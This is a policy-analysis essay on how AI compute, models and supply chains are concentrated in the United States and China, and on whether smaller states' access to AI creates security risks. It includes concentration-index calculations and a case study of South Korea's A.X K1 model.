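# How AI capability is distributed across countries, and whether smaller states' access to it is a security risk

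## The argument in outline and the terms it needs

A few companies in the United States and China make the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, and people in most other countries use what those companies sell or give away. The two countries also hold about nine-tenths of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). People disagree about what this means for security. One argument holds that AI lets weaker states mount attacks that used to be beyond them, and that the companies and governments that produce AI largely control how far it does so. Critics reply that most states could not make much use of such tools, or that the real danger for a small country is losing access to them. Judging between these views requires knowing how a model is made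 and who can run it.

### How a frontier model is made and used

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, such as those behind Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. "General-purpose" means that the same model can write code, summarise a document or plan a task. The model is a network of simple processing units, and each connection between units has a number for its strength. These numbers, called weights, are what the developer pays to produce, and anyone who has them can run the model.

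The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, divides the development of a model into stages. Developers first collect and clean an immense amount of text, images and other data. In pre-training, they feed this data to a neural network, and an algorithm adjusts the network's weights whenever it gets something wrong. This takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers reward answers that people prefer or that a computer can check as correct, and teach the model to refuse harmful requests. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

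Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI models. Since chips differ, analysts often count it in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the compute of a single H100 chip from the American company Nvidia. A trained model uses compute for every answer, and newer "reasoning" models use more because they work through many intermediate steps before they reply. So a state that got a trained model for free would still need chips to run it.

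Outsiders can access a model in two main ways. The first is hosted access, in which the user sends a request over the internet to a company's computers and receives an answer, while the model's weights stay on those computers. The company can log or block the request, close the account, or switch the model off. Anthropic switched off its two most advanced models worldwide in June 2026 after an order from the US government. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) starts from this episode.

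The alternative is an open-weight model, whose weights the developer publishes for anyone to download. People often call such models "open source", but the developer usually keeps back the training data and code. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) explains that the developer can then neither recall the weights nor see what anyone does with them. Users can retrain the model until it stops refusing requests, and one person who has done so can share the altered copy with many others. The framework is partly the work of Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models, so it is unlikely to be hostile to them.

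Anyone who has a model's weights still needs the hardware to run it. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters (roughly, weights), and Moonshot recommends at least sixty-four linked AI chips to run it. For this reason, Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest open models to come mainly from well-resourced actors. A small criminal gang may be unable to get sixty-four such chips, but most governments probably could, unless export controls prevented them.

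AI capability can also spread through distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some researchers have done this with as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation needs an existing teacher, so it cannot advance the frontier, but it can spread abilities even from models whose weights have never left the company that built them.

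### Producer states, smaller states and other attackers

A producer state is home to frontier developers, which in practice means the United States or China. Woodward and Rogoyski call all other countries "dependent states", including Britain. "Smaller state" is used more narrowly here, for any country, rich or poor, that has no frontier developer and lacks the military weight of a great power. Russia is therefore neither a producer nor a smaller state.

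That leaves a very mixed group. Ukraine is building AI for its war with Russia, and *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) cites a Ukrainian system that scans drone footage and flags roughly 12,000 Russian targets a week. Iran designed the Shahed attack drones that Russia now builds, and North Korea has agreed to send up to 12,000 workers to the Russian site that makes them. Turkey is a NATO member that sells armed drones abroad. The United Arab Emirates has far more money than the others and has published its own open-weight models, called Falcon. It accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China in exchange for a partnership with the United States. Estonia, which runs much of its public administration online, seems more likely to be a target of cyberattacks than a source of them. Ghana's more pressing concern is probably whether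 it can afford and use AI at all.

Few statements about what "smaller states" will do with AI can be true of all seven. We can learn almost nothing about Estonia from evidence about Iran, and a policy that treats the two alike will be wrong for one of them.

Attacks by criminal gangs, terrorist groups and individuals fall outside the question. They matter, but they are poor evidence about states, because uplift depends on the attacker's existing skills and resources. Uplift is what an attacker can do with an AI tool beyond what it could do without it. Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink (2025), in *Addressing the Risks that Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security*, describe criminals who used Claude to plan and carry out parts of ransomware operations, including choosing which data to steal and how much ransom to demand. They are concerned because such criminals would otherwise have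 needed technical skill and staff. A state that employs hackers already has both, so the same tool may add much less. But a state can also run large models that a gang cannot.

States and armed groups are not always easy to separate. Iran tests drone designs in Ukraine and applies the lessons to systems that later reach the Houthis in Yemen and Hezbollah in Lebanon. An attack should be attributed to a state if that state's government directs it, whoever launches the drone or types the commands.

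### The four claims

The argument that smaller states' access to AI is a danger, and one that producers can control, comes down to four claims:

1. Frontier capability comes from very few places.
2. Smaller states get it mainly through channels that producers control.
3. It gives them real uplift in cyberattacks or weapons.
4. So producers' decisions shape the danger.

Claim 1 would be false if developers outside the United States and China built models as good as the leading ones, or if training became so cheap that location stopped mattering. Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates that better algorithms alone halve the compute needed for a given performance about every eight months, so a determined state can always build last year's model. This does not refute the claim, because the leading models also improve. But it would matter a great deal if last year's model were good enough for the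 attack a state planned.

Claim 2 could fail in more ways. A state might train its own model, steal someone else's weights, distil a hosted model or download one that is already public. Producers do decide whether to publish weights, and China could stop its companies from publishing future ones. But a producer can't take back weights it has already published, whereas it can withdraw hosted access at any time. The claim is therefore strong for hosted models and weak for any open-weight model already in circulation.

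Claim 3 compares what a state does with AI to what it could have done without it, and news stories rarely cover the second part. A report that a state's hackers used a chatbot does not by itself show uplift. Uplift means that without the chatbot the attack would have failed, come later or hit fewer targets. The claim is false wherever the state's own staff or black-market tools would have done as well. It is also false if the obstacle was one that software can't remove, such as a shortage of explosives or engines.

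Either of claims 2 and 3 can be true without the other, and claim 4 needs both. Suppose that Ghana's ministries relied entirely on American hosted models but used them only for paperwork. Claim 2 would hold but claim 3 would not, and there would be no danger for producers to shape. Suppose instead that Iran's hackers ran a downloaded Chinese model on Iranian servers and got better at their work. The uplift would be real, but neither Washington nor Beijing could then take the model away. A smaller state may also gain on the battlefield without a frontier model, since the Ukrainian targeting system relies on machine vision, a narrower kind of AI.

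So claim 4 requires claims 2 and 3 to be true of the same tool held by the same state. Even then, claim 4 is a matter of degree. Woodward and Rogoyski observe that the AI-run attacks seen so far got in through unpatched systems, default passwords and exposed services. If later attacks do the same, a target that fixes these weaknesses may protect itself better than a producer could.

### Where the argument comes from

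The worry predates current models. Kreps (2021), in *Democratizing Harm*, a paper for the Brookings Institution, compared AI with nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons required money, natural resources and scientific expertise that only a wealthy and capable state could bring together, and the states that had the technology wanted to keep it from others. AI needed less capital, some of it was open source, and companies and universities did more than governments to develop it. Kreps therefore thought AI was already spreading fast to less advanced states and even to non-state groups.

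The paper is mainly about nonstate groups, and its figures are about them. It cites a count of 440 cases in which nonstate actors used armed drones, all but seven of them in the Middle East and North Africa. These drones may not have had any AI on board.

Part of the comparison is out of date, because a frontier model that costs hundreds of millions of dollars looks more like a weapons programme than Kreps allowed. The point about low cost still holds for the simpler software that steers a drone. Kreps also made an exception, which still holds, for AI developed by a military. A group that wanted it would have to steal it or form a relationship with one of the main producers. This is an early version of claim 2.

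In *AI and International Security*, written in 2023 for UNIDIR, the United Nations' institute for disarmament research, Puscas paid more attention to states. Puscas argued that once AI software exists, anyone can repurpose it at minimal cost, so it is hard to keep from hostile governments or groups. "Irresponsible" states could add AI to conventional weapons that previously had no autonomy, and language models might help with complex, large-scale cyberattacks. Puscas acknowledged that the worst cases had not happened and remained partly speculation.

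Both authors support claim 3, at least as a forecast, but their view is hard to reconcile with claim 4, because if AI spreads as easily as they thought, producers cannot do much to stop it. Kreps made this point about outright bans and put more hope in smaller measures, such as software limits that drone makers build into their products.

By 2025 the disagreement was public. Boulanin and colleagues, at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the United Nations' disarmament office, wrote that openly available AI could make countries more equal, including militarily, with disruptive results. But they also wrote that restricting it could increase tension between countries that have it and those that don't, and push those without it towards other destabilising measures. They asked a small group of experts whether generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code, was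 bringing new threats or mostly extending old ones. Nine of the fourteen who answered about the digital domain said new threats, as did three of the eleven who answered about the physical domain. These numbers are too small to settle anything, but they suggest that claim 3 is easier to argue for cyberattacks than for weapons.

Two works from August 2026 each supply about half of the argument in its current form. Kempkey and colleagues examine wars other than those between great powers and conclude that advanced AI is likely to make them more dangerous to the rest of the world. Their whole analysis depends on weaker states and groups getting sufficiently capable AI. They do not try to predict when that will happen, and they do not say how much more dangerous these wars would become. Their conclusion is more a reason to investigate claim 3 than evidence for it.

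Woodward and Rogoyski contribute the argument's claim about control, that "whoever produces the frontier controls the frontier". The June withdrawal showed that a government will use that control. However, their main example of an AI-run attack is a 2025 espionage campaign that Anthropic attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. In that case, one producer state misused a model from the other, so the example doesn't show what a smaller state could have done.

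### Two rival views

One rival view is that a state's ability to use AI matters more than its access to it. The United Nations panel found that access alone does not bring equal benefit, because states also need data, skills and working institutions to get results from AI. The political scientist Michael Horowitz, whom Kempkey and colleagues cite, has suggested that AI could favour states able to integrate it at scale.

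The other is that being denied AI is the greater danger for a smaller state. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that attackers will get near-frontier models anyway, through open weights or ordinary commercial accounts, so a country that loses access to frontier models must defend itself with weaker tools.

If the ability view is right, claim 3 is false for many states, however freely they can obtain AI. Someone who holds the denial view can accept that producers' decisions affect the danger, but disputes the assumption that withholding AI reduces it.

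## How concentrated AI development is, by country and by company

Claim 1, that frontier capability comes from very few places, is the easiest of the four to check because researchers have counted the chips, data centres, models and, to some extent, users. By nearly every count, the United States and China have most of the total and other countries have little. The counts differ on how far China trails the United States, and a few put China ahead. Most of these differences arise because the counts measure different things.

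### Measuring concentration

Economists often sum up concentration in a single number, the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI). To calculate it, one squares each participant's percentage share and adds up the squares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculated the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of squared percentage shares, for each step of the AI supply chain. If one country had everything, the index would be 100², or 10,000. Four countries with a quarter each would give 2,500. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized participants that would produce the same value. American antitrust agencies call a market highly concentrated when its index is above 1,800.

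The best current figures on where AI chips are come from customs records. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of estimates by a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. The group published this estimate in October 2026. The two shares give:

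72² + 10² = 5,184 + 100 = 5,284

Other countries have the remaining 18%, which would add almost nothing to the index if many countries split it and 18², or 324, if a single country had all of it. So the index lies between 5,284 and 5,608, and the world's AI compute is about as concentrated as if 1.8 or 1.9 countries shared it equally.

The United States is the only dominant country, accounting for 98% of the 5,284 points. China is a distant second, and the rest of the world combined has more AI compute than China.

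The estimate is possible because nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory, and their shipments from there appear in customs records. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the estimate, says that China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number. Its share of compute is lower because it relies more on weaker chips.

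### Where the "90%" comes from

The United States and China are often said to have a higher share, 90% of the world's AI compute between them. The United Nations panel's "nine-tenths" is one version of this figure, which seems to come from a single dataset. For *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) gathered public information on about 500 AI supercomputers and found that, as of March 2025, the United States had about 75% of their combined performance and China 15%.

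The dataset contains the systems the researchers could find, which are not the 500 largest in the world. They estimate that it covers only 10–20% of world capacity. It includes about half of Meta's capacity and none of Apple's, and they warn that one additional system could change the shares significantly. They still think the country shares are roughly right because they checked them against other data.

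Even within the dataset, the size of the American lead depends on how chip performance is measured. AI chips can calculate with numbers stored in 16 bits or, faster but less precisely, in 8. The American share of 75% and the Chinese share of 15% are based on 16-bit performance, a ratio of five to one. Pilz and colleagues also rated each system at the shortest number format its chips support. By that measure, the United States had 850,000 H100-equivalents, China 110,000 and the European Union 50,000, which puts the American lead over China at nearly eight to one.

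Later publications dropped most of these caveats. Epoch AI restated the figures in May 2025 as shares of global performance. Staff at the US Federal Reserve (2026) did treat the Chinese numbers as lower bounds, because outsiders can verify so few Chinese systems. But *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), a note from the Japanese bank MUFG, states that the United States "controls" about 75% of frontier compute. Pilz and colleagues had measured only where the machines are, and a company in Singapore can rent one in Texas.

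The customs estimate is a better guide because it is meant to cover all the chips rather than a sample, and it is more than a year newer. The American share is almost the same in both, but the customs estimate puts China's share at 10% instead of 15% and that of all other countries at 18% instead of 10%. Relying on the "90%" therefore underestimates the compute outside the producer states by almost half. On the older figures, the HHI would be at least 5,850.

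A third method, based on the power capacity of data centres, gives a similar American share. Xie, Bistline and colleagues (2026), in *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization*, searched public records for data centres equipped for AI and identified 13.8 gigawatts of capacity in 2024, 67% of it in the United States. Power is only a rough proxy for compute, since older chips do less computation with the same electricity.

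It is much harder to find out which smaller states have the remaining 18%. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, calculate that Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together have less computing power than a single site that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. They know of no major concentration of AI chips in operation in Australia, Italy or South Korea. Yet Xie and colleagues estimate that AI data centres in the United States, China and South Korea used about 80% of the electricity that such centres consumed worldwide in 2024.

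Both can be right, because Xie and colleagues include mixed-use buildings whose power supply and cooling suggest AI work, while Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy look for known stocks of chips. But a government wanting to know how much AI compute South Korea has would get very different answers from the two.

### Who owns the chips and who uses them

American companies own some of the chips outside the United States, so ownership is distributed differently from location. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates ownership by dividing total chip sales among buyers, using company accounts, analysts' estimates and studies of large data centres. At the end of 2025, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute. Google alone had about a quarter, the equivalent of 5 million H100s, mostly in chips of its own design.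 Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, less than any one of the five American companies.

The ownership figure for China's share is only half the customs estimate. It leaves out smuggled chips, and Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Since the world total was about 20 million, adding them would raise China's share to between 8% and 9%, so smuggling could explain most of the difference. Both figures also leave out machines that Chinese companies rent abroad, so both may understate the compute available to Chinese developers.

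Ownership looks far less concentrated by company than by country. Google's 25% contributes 625 points to the HHI, and Meta's roughly 10% contributes about 100. If the other three American companies split their 36% evenly, they add 432. The total is about 1,160, well under the 1,800 mark, and a less even split would raise it only a little.

The company figure is more relevant if each company chooses its own customers, since a buyer refused by Google can then try Microsoft. But if the US government can give orders to all five companies, as it gave one to Anthropic in June 2026, the country figure is more relevant, because the buyer faces a single seller for most of the world's compute. Claim 4 is about producers' decisions, so it is much stronger in the second case.

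Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026) shows that most frontier developers do not own the chips they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon. The five developers with the most compute are OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta. Together they probably had less than half of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

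The estimate for OpenAI is the most reliable, because the company disclosed that its data centres could draw 1.9 gigawatts. That converts to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or 10–15% of the world's working total. Anthropic probably had over 1 million and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. The figures for Google and Meta are closer to guesses. The two companies own about a third of the world's AI compute, and their frontier laboratories may use half of that.

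Some of the remaining AI compute goes to Meta's platforms, where the company uses a large part of its chips to choose which posts and advertisements people see. About half of Google's AI compute goes to its cloud business, which rents much of it to outside customers. Smaller developers also use some AI compute, as do companies that run open-weight models or build AI for biology, robotics and images.

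Frontier developers are ahead without having most of the world's chips, so a lot of existing hardware could run someone else's model if its owner agreed. A smaller state that wants to run a large open-weight model needs only a tiny part of that hardware, though it may well have to rent it from an American company.

### Counting and comparing models

China does much better in counts of models than in counts of chips. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China, 5 from South Korea, and one each from Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom. In Akimitsu's sample for the same year, China leads with 79 of 164 frontier models, and the United States has 68.

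Both counts draw on data from the same research group, so the difference must come mainly from the choice of models. Stanford lists only models that people have judged notable, for instance because they advanced the state of the art, have historical significance or attracted many citations. Its total for 2025 is only 95 models, so Akimitsu's sample evidently has looser criteria, which favour a country whose companies release many models. Stanford also credits a model to a country if at least one of the model's authors works at an institution there, so it counts some models twice.

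Companies made 87 of the 95 notable models, and universities working alone made one. OpenAI released 19, Google 12 and Alibaba 11, the most of any Chinese company. LG's research arm released four, which is probably most of South Korea's total. A single company can apparently be enough to put a country on the list.

Akimitsu puts the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) of concentration among developers at about 490 in 2025, equivalent to about twenty organisations of equal size. When the index is calculated by country, the 79 Chinese and 68 American models alone bring it to about 4,040. Many developers compete to make models, but nearly all of that competition is within China and the United States.

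Raw counts give a modest university model the same weight as OpenAI's best model. Weighting by training compute removes most of the smaller entrants. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* adds up the estimated training compute of notable models and finds that the United States and China account for nearly all of it. This supports claim 1 better than the raw counts do, although the compute figures for recent American models are estimates because the companies no longer publish them.

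Estimates of quality differ too. *US vs China*, a website of such comparisons, uses Stanford's data to report that the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7 percentage points in March 2026. The scores come from Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers. Analysts at Brookings still see a clear American lead across a wide range of tests, including mathematics, programming and long tasks that a model does alone, and put China several months or more behind. Ordinary users' questions are probably too easy to separate the best models, so the harder tests are a better guide to what a skilled attacker or defender could do.

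China can come close to the United States with far fewer chips because training one excellent model takes only a small part of a large country's compute. The rest determines how many people the model can serve and how many experiments its developers can run. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would draw level that year and that the United States would keep a large advantage in total compute, and the second prediction has held up better than the first.

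Usage figures are the least reliable. Akimitsu used data from OpenRouter, a service through which programmers can send requests to many models. In July 2026, Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66% of activity there and American developers for 33%. But this data excludes people using ChatGPT on their phones and companies buying directly from Anthropic. OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily, so they are probably more sensitive to price than most users.

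Revenue gives almost the opposite result. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Revenue understates Chinese influence, because a developer earns nothing when someone downloads its model and runs it on their own computers. Neither number is a fair estimate of China's share of the world's AI use.

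### The supply chain

Some steps in making an AI chip are far more concentrated than model development. Akimitsu's HHI figures, as of July 2026, are for companies, so they are comparable to the 1,160 for chip owners, not the 5,284 for countries.

| Step | Largest share | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models (on OpenRouter) | 19%, one provider | about 1,150 |
| Cloud computing | 63%, three companies | 1,410 |
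| Chip design software | 74%, three companies | 2,030 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57%, one company | 4,174 |
| Advanced packaging | 90%, TSMC (Taiwan) | 8,100 |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | 100%, ASML (Netherlands) | about 10,000 |

Only the Dutch company ASML makes extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits onto silicon. Factories in Taiwan make 92% of the most advanced processors, and the Taiwanese company TSMC also does most of the packaging. Three companies make high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. The largest has a 57% share, and the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a measure of market concentration that sums the squares of companies' percentage shares, is 4,174. This implies that the other two have just over a fifth each. If SK Hynix is the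 largest, the two South Korean companies make nearly four-fifths of the world's supply.

None of these three places has a frontier developer, but neither producer state could replace what they make for at least several years. American companies depend heavily on them. Epoch AI found that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, by value, in 2025. TSMC began production in the United States that year, but Stanford HAI still describes the world's AI hardware as dependent on one manufacturer in Taiwan.

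China has tried hardest to do without these suppliers and has found it difficult. Huawei's AI chips have overtaken Nvidia's as the main source of AI computing power in China. But Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% as much by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips.

China has a strong position in the raw materials for chips. It makes about 99% of the world's primary gallium, and it banned gallium exports to the United States in 2024. Ruberry (2026), in *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China*, reports that more than 5% of American chipmakers' equipment and materials come from China, and that China possesses some 90% of the rare earths needed to make chips. Akimitsu's figures suggest that 90% is China's share of the world's rare earth processing, while its share of mining is 69%. Other countries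 could build refineries, so this dependence is less permanent than it looks.

The danger in such dependence is seldom the price. Akimitsu shows this with a standard result from economics. If an input makes up a fraction θ of a product's cost, then a small percentage rise in the input's price raises the product's cost by θ times that percentage:

∂ ln C / ∂ ln p = θ

If a metal accounts for 0.1% of the cost of a chip, doubling the metal's price would make the chip only about 0.1% more expensive. But without the metal, nobody could make the chip. A supplier of a cheap, irreplaceable input therefore has much more leverage from refusing to sell than from raising its price.

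The two producer states also depend on other countries. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea could slow AI development in both, but they could not stop anyone from using existing models and chips, since a data centre keeps working when its owner can no longer buy new hardware. This leverage doesn't help Ghana or Estonia, which supply nothing that the producers can't get elsewhere.

### Which measures are becoming more concentrated

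Compute is becoming more concentrated on most measures. The five large American owners had 63% of it in early 2024 and 71% at the end of 2025, while the Chinese companies' share fell. The United States has taken 72% of new AI compute since 2022, and 何 reports that it took 78% in the first half of 2026. Xie and colleagues expect the American share of AI data-centre capacity to rise from 67% in 2024 to 73% in 2030, if companies build what they have announced. The ten largest national markets would then have 93% of capacity. These projections may understate China's share, because China publishes little about its plans. The Federal Reserve's staff left China out of their chart of planned sites for that reason.

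Frontier developers' share of the world's compute is also growing. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year through 2025, while the world's roughly tripled in 2025. Epoch AI calculates in its newsletter on frontier laboratories that if two companies had 20% of the world's compute and grew a third faster than the world as a whole, they would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. Such growth may not last because it would need enormous spending, but it had not slowed much by the autumn of 2026. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in that year's third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

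Models show a different pattern, with the United States and China becoming more evenly matched. According to *US vs China*, the best American models led by 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points in early 2023, compared with the 2.7 points on Arena in March 2026. The earlier figures come from other tests, so the comparison is rough, but the lead has shrunk a great deal. Other countries, however, seem to be dropping out, as Akimitsu's HHI for the nationality of model developers rose from about 2,977 in 2023 to about 5,539 in 2026.

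The last of these values deserves little weight because it is based on only 23 models released up to July. A split of 16, 6 and 1 between three countries would produce exactly 5,539, and moving one model from the leading country to the runner-up would lower the index to about 5,200. The 2025 value of roughly 4,040 is much more reliable because it is based on 164 models, and it still points to a substantial rise since 2023.

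A country can lose share and still have far more compute than before, because the total is growing quickly. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. In March 2025 the world's largest AI supercomputer, xAI's Colossus, had the power of about 200,000 H100s. By the end of that year, this was only 1% of the AI compute that chipmakers had sold.

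## What smaller states can build and use on their own

A state without a frontier developer can still buy chips, adapt a downloaded model, or train a smaller one. Governments back such projects under the name "sovereign AI", which means putting AI computing, models or data under national control. The more these efforts succeed, the weaker claim 2 becomes, because producers would no longer decide what smaller states can have.

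### What governments are paying for

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, keeps an index of these efforts called *The Rise of Sovereign AI*. The August 2026 update lists 185 projects outside the United States and China. To be included, a project must have government backing, an explicit link to national strategic interests, and substantial public investment in domestic computing, models or data. Infrastructure such as data centres and supercomputers makes up 59% of the projects, models 32% and data 9%.

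A count like this gives every project the same weight. One entry is Abu Dhabi's Sovereign AI Cloud, which has a budget of $3.54 billion and more than 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. Another is a computing centre at the University of Cape Town, which has a grant of about $4.2 million and a target of about 100 users in its first year.

Disclosed spending is a better guide, and most of it comes from very few countries. The United Arab Emirates and Japan account for nearly two-thirds, and the ten largest spenders for about 90%. Other countries rarely disclose more than a few hundred million dollars in total, roughly the cost of building a single leading model from scratch. The sums mix plans, signed contracts and money already spent, because governments often don't distinguish between them in their documents. A government that announces a lot therefore looks like a bigger spender than one that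 builds quietly. Secret military programmes would not appear in the figures at all.

Sovereign AI projects are spread much more widely than the money for them. CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) counts 67 countries with projects, 40% of which have only one. The ten countries that joined in the first half of 2026 all have low or middle incomes, and one of them, Ghana, has a computing project. Ukraine has a defence data platform, and Turkey funds models for health and finance. Only a handful of places, such as India, South Korea, Taiwan and the United Kingdom, have working programmes for all three of computing, models and data. India and the United Kingdom have nuclear weapons, so the term "smaller state" fits them poorly.

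### How a national data centre changes the dependence

Most sovereign projects rely on foreign companies. According to CNAS, 63% of national infrastructure and model projects disclose a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company, so about half of all projects have a known American partner. Nvidia supplies the chips for 45% of the infrastructure projects. The real shares are probably higher, since the hardware for some projects is undisclosed. The share with no disclosed foreign partner has risen from 31% to 37% since April 2026, but these projects may still run on Nvidia chips.

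A ministry that runs an open-weight model in its own data centre, instead of using a hosted American one, doesn't need a foreign company to process its requests. But it still depends on an American chip designer for its next generation of chips, and usually on foreign manufacturers for servers and spare parts.

The ministry therefore now depends on a chip company instead of a cloud company. A cut-off would now hurt over years instead of hours. This helps a government that fears losing AI in the middle of a crisis, but does much less for one that wants to keep up with the frontier for a decade.

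Less has changed in Abu Dhabi, where the data stays in the emirate but the American company Oracle operates the cloud service, so an order from Washington could presumably still interrupt it. A data centre at home is also within range of neighbouring countries' weapons, a risk that a government renting computers in Virginia would not face. Tech Policy Press' *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* reports that Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates during the conflict between the United States and Iran that began in February 2026.

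Few analysts treat AI sovereignty as self-sufficiency. Brookings' *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (2026) defines sovereignty as a range of strategies that help a country make its own decisions about AI. Georgetown University's CSET prefers the term "partial sovereignty" and gives Singapore as one example. Singapore makes no cutting-edge AI chips and works with Google and Alibaba on cloud computing, but it has built language models for Southeast Asia and tries to keep control of data and applications.

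Some model projects build on a model supplied by another company. Of roughly 63 model projects in the CNAS index, 25 disclose which existing model they adapted, and 14 of these used Llama, from the American company Meta. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, by index co-author Pablo Chavez, also lists 14 uses of Llama in the January 2026 data, so the count has apparently not risen since. In that data, Mistral, from France, had seven uses, Google's Gemma six and Alibaba's Qwen five.

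The Chinese share is growing from a low base. Qwen appeared in one national project before 2025 and now appears in projects in Egypt, Singapore, Thailand, Uganda and the United Arab Emirates. The Emirates had accepted limits on its cooperation with China in return for American technology. But its K2-Think model, released in September 2025, builds on Qwen, which developers can download without cooperating with Alibaba.

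States that rely on downloaded models depend on developers continuing to release new ones. Chavez notes that Meta has called its newer Muse Spark model unsuitable for open release in its current form, and that Alibaba has also signalled a more closed approach. If both companies stopped releasing open models, states that build on them would gradually fall behind. Some governments are preparing for this by training models from scratch. According to CNAS, about 40% of model projects do so, and about two-thirds of these models have fewer than 70 billion parameters, compared with 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3.

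### A worked example: South Korea's A.X K1

South Korea has tried harder than most. Its government runs a contest to develop a national model, and one entry was A.X K1 from the telecoms company SK Telecom. SK Telecom's *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) gives enough detail to estimate how much computation the training took. A common rule of thumb is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the number of arithmetic operations, N the number of active parameters and D the number of tokens, the words and word fragments in the training text. The 6 comes from the work done for each parameter on each token. Using the parameter takes about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust it takes about four more.

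A.X K1 has 519 billion parameters, but it is a "mixture of experts". Most of its layers contain 192 specialised blocks, of which the model picks eight for each token, alongside one that it always uses. Only 33 billion parameters are therefore active at a time. With about 10 trillion tokens, the estimate is

6 × (33 × 10⁹) × (10 × 10¹²) ≈ 2 × 10²⁴ operations

SK Telecom's own plan gives a similar figure of about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, based on 1,024 Nvidia H200 chips each running at 3.84 × 10¹⁴ operations a second for 75 days. The chips ran more slowly than planned, so the company increased their number to 1,536 and trained for about 73 days.

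By the rule of thumb, this is one-fiftieth of 10²⁶ operations, a threshold that US export rules once used. SK Telecom's cluster would have needed about ten years to perform that many. OpenAI had 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so OpenAI had about a thousand times as much compute as this cluster.

It would be wrong to conclude that A.X K1 is a fiftieth as useful. SK Telecom compared it with two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and GLM-4.6, and published these scores for all three in their reasoning modes:

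| Test | A.X K1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME25 (competition mathematics) | 89.8 | 88.4 | 86.0 |
| KMMLU (general knowledge in Korean) | 80.2 | 76.5 | 79.9 |
| KoBALT (Korean language) | 48.8 | 59.7 | 59.2 |
| AA-LCR (long documents) | 36.0 | 53.3 | 54.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions) | 8.6 | 13.0 | 13.3 |

A.X K1 was slightly ahead in mathematics and far behind on long documents. The company blames its weaker results mainly on having less compute. That is plausible, but compute can't be the whole explanation, because the next version, A.X K2, did better with less. It also has 33 billion active parameters, and SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) puts its pre-training at about 8.2 trillion tokens. The formula gives 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations, nearly a fifth less than for A.X K1. Yet *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지 "실사용·기술 경쟁력 높일 것"* (안 and 서, 2026)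 reports an average gain of 32.2 percentage points across 14 tests.

SK Telecom credits the gain largely to better data, much of which came from abroad. Most of its English web text came from a collection published by Nvidia, and it used stronger open-weight models, as well as its own, to generate additional training text. So a model trained "from scratch" can still depend on one American company for both chips and text, and on other developers' models for some of its training text.

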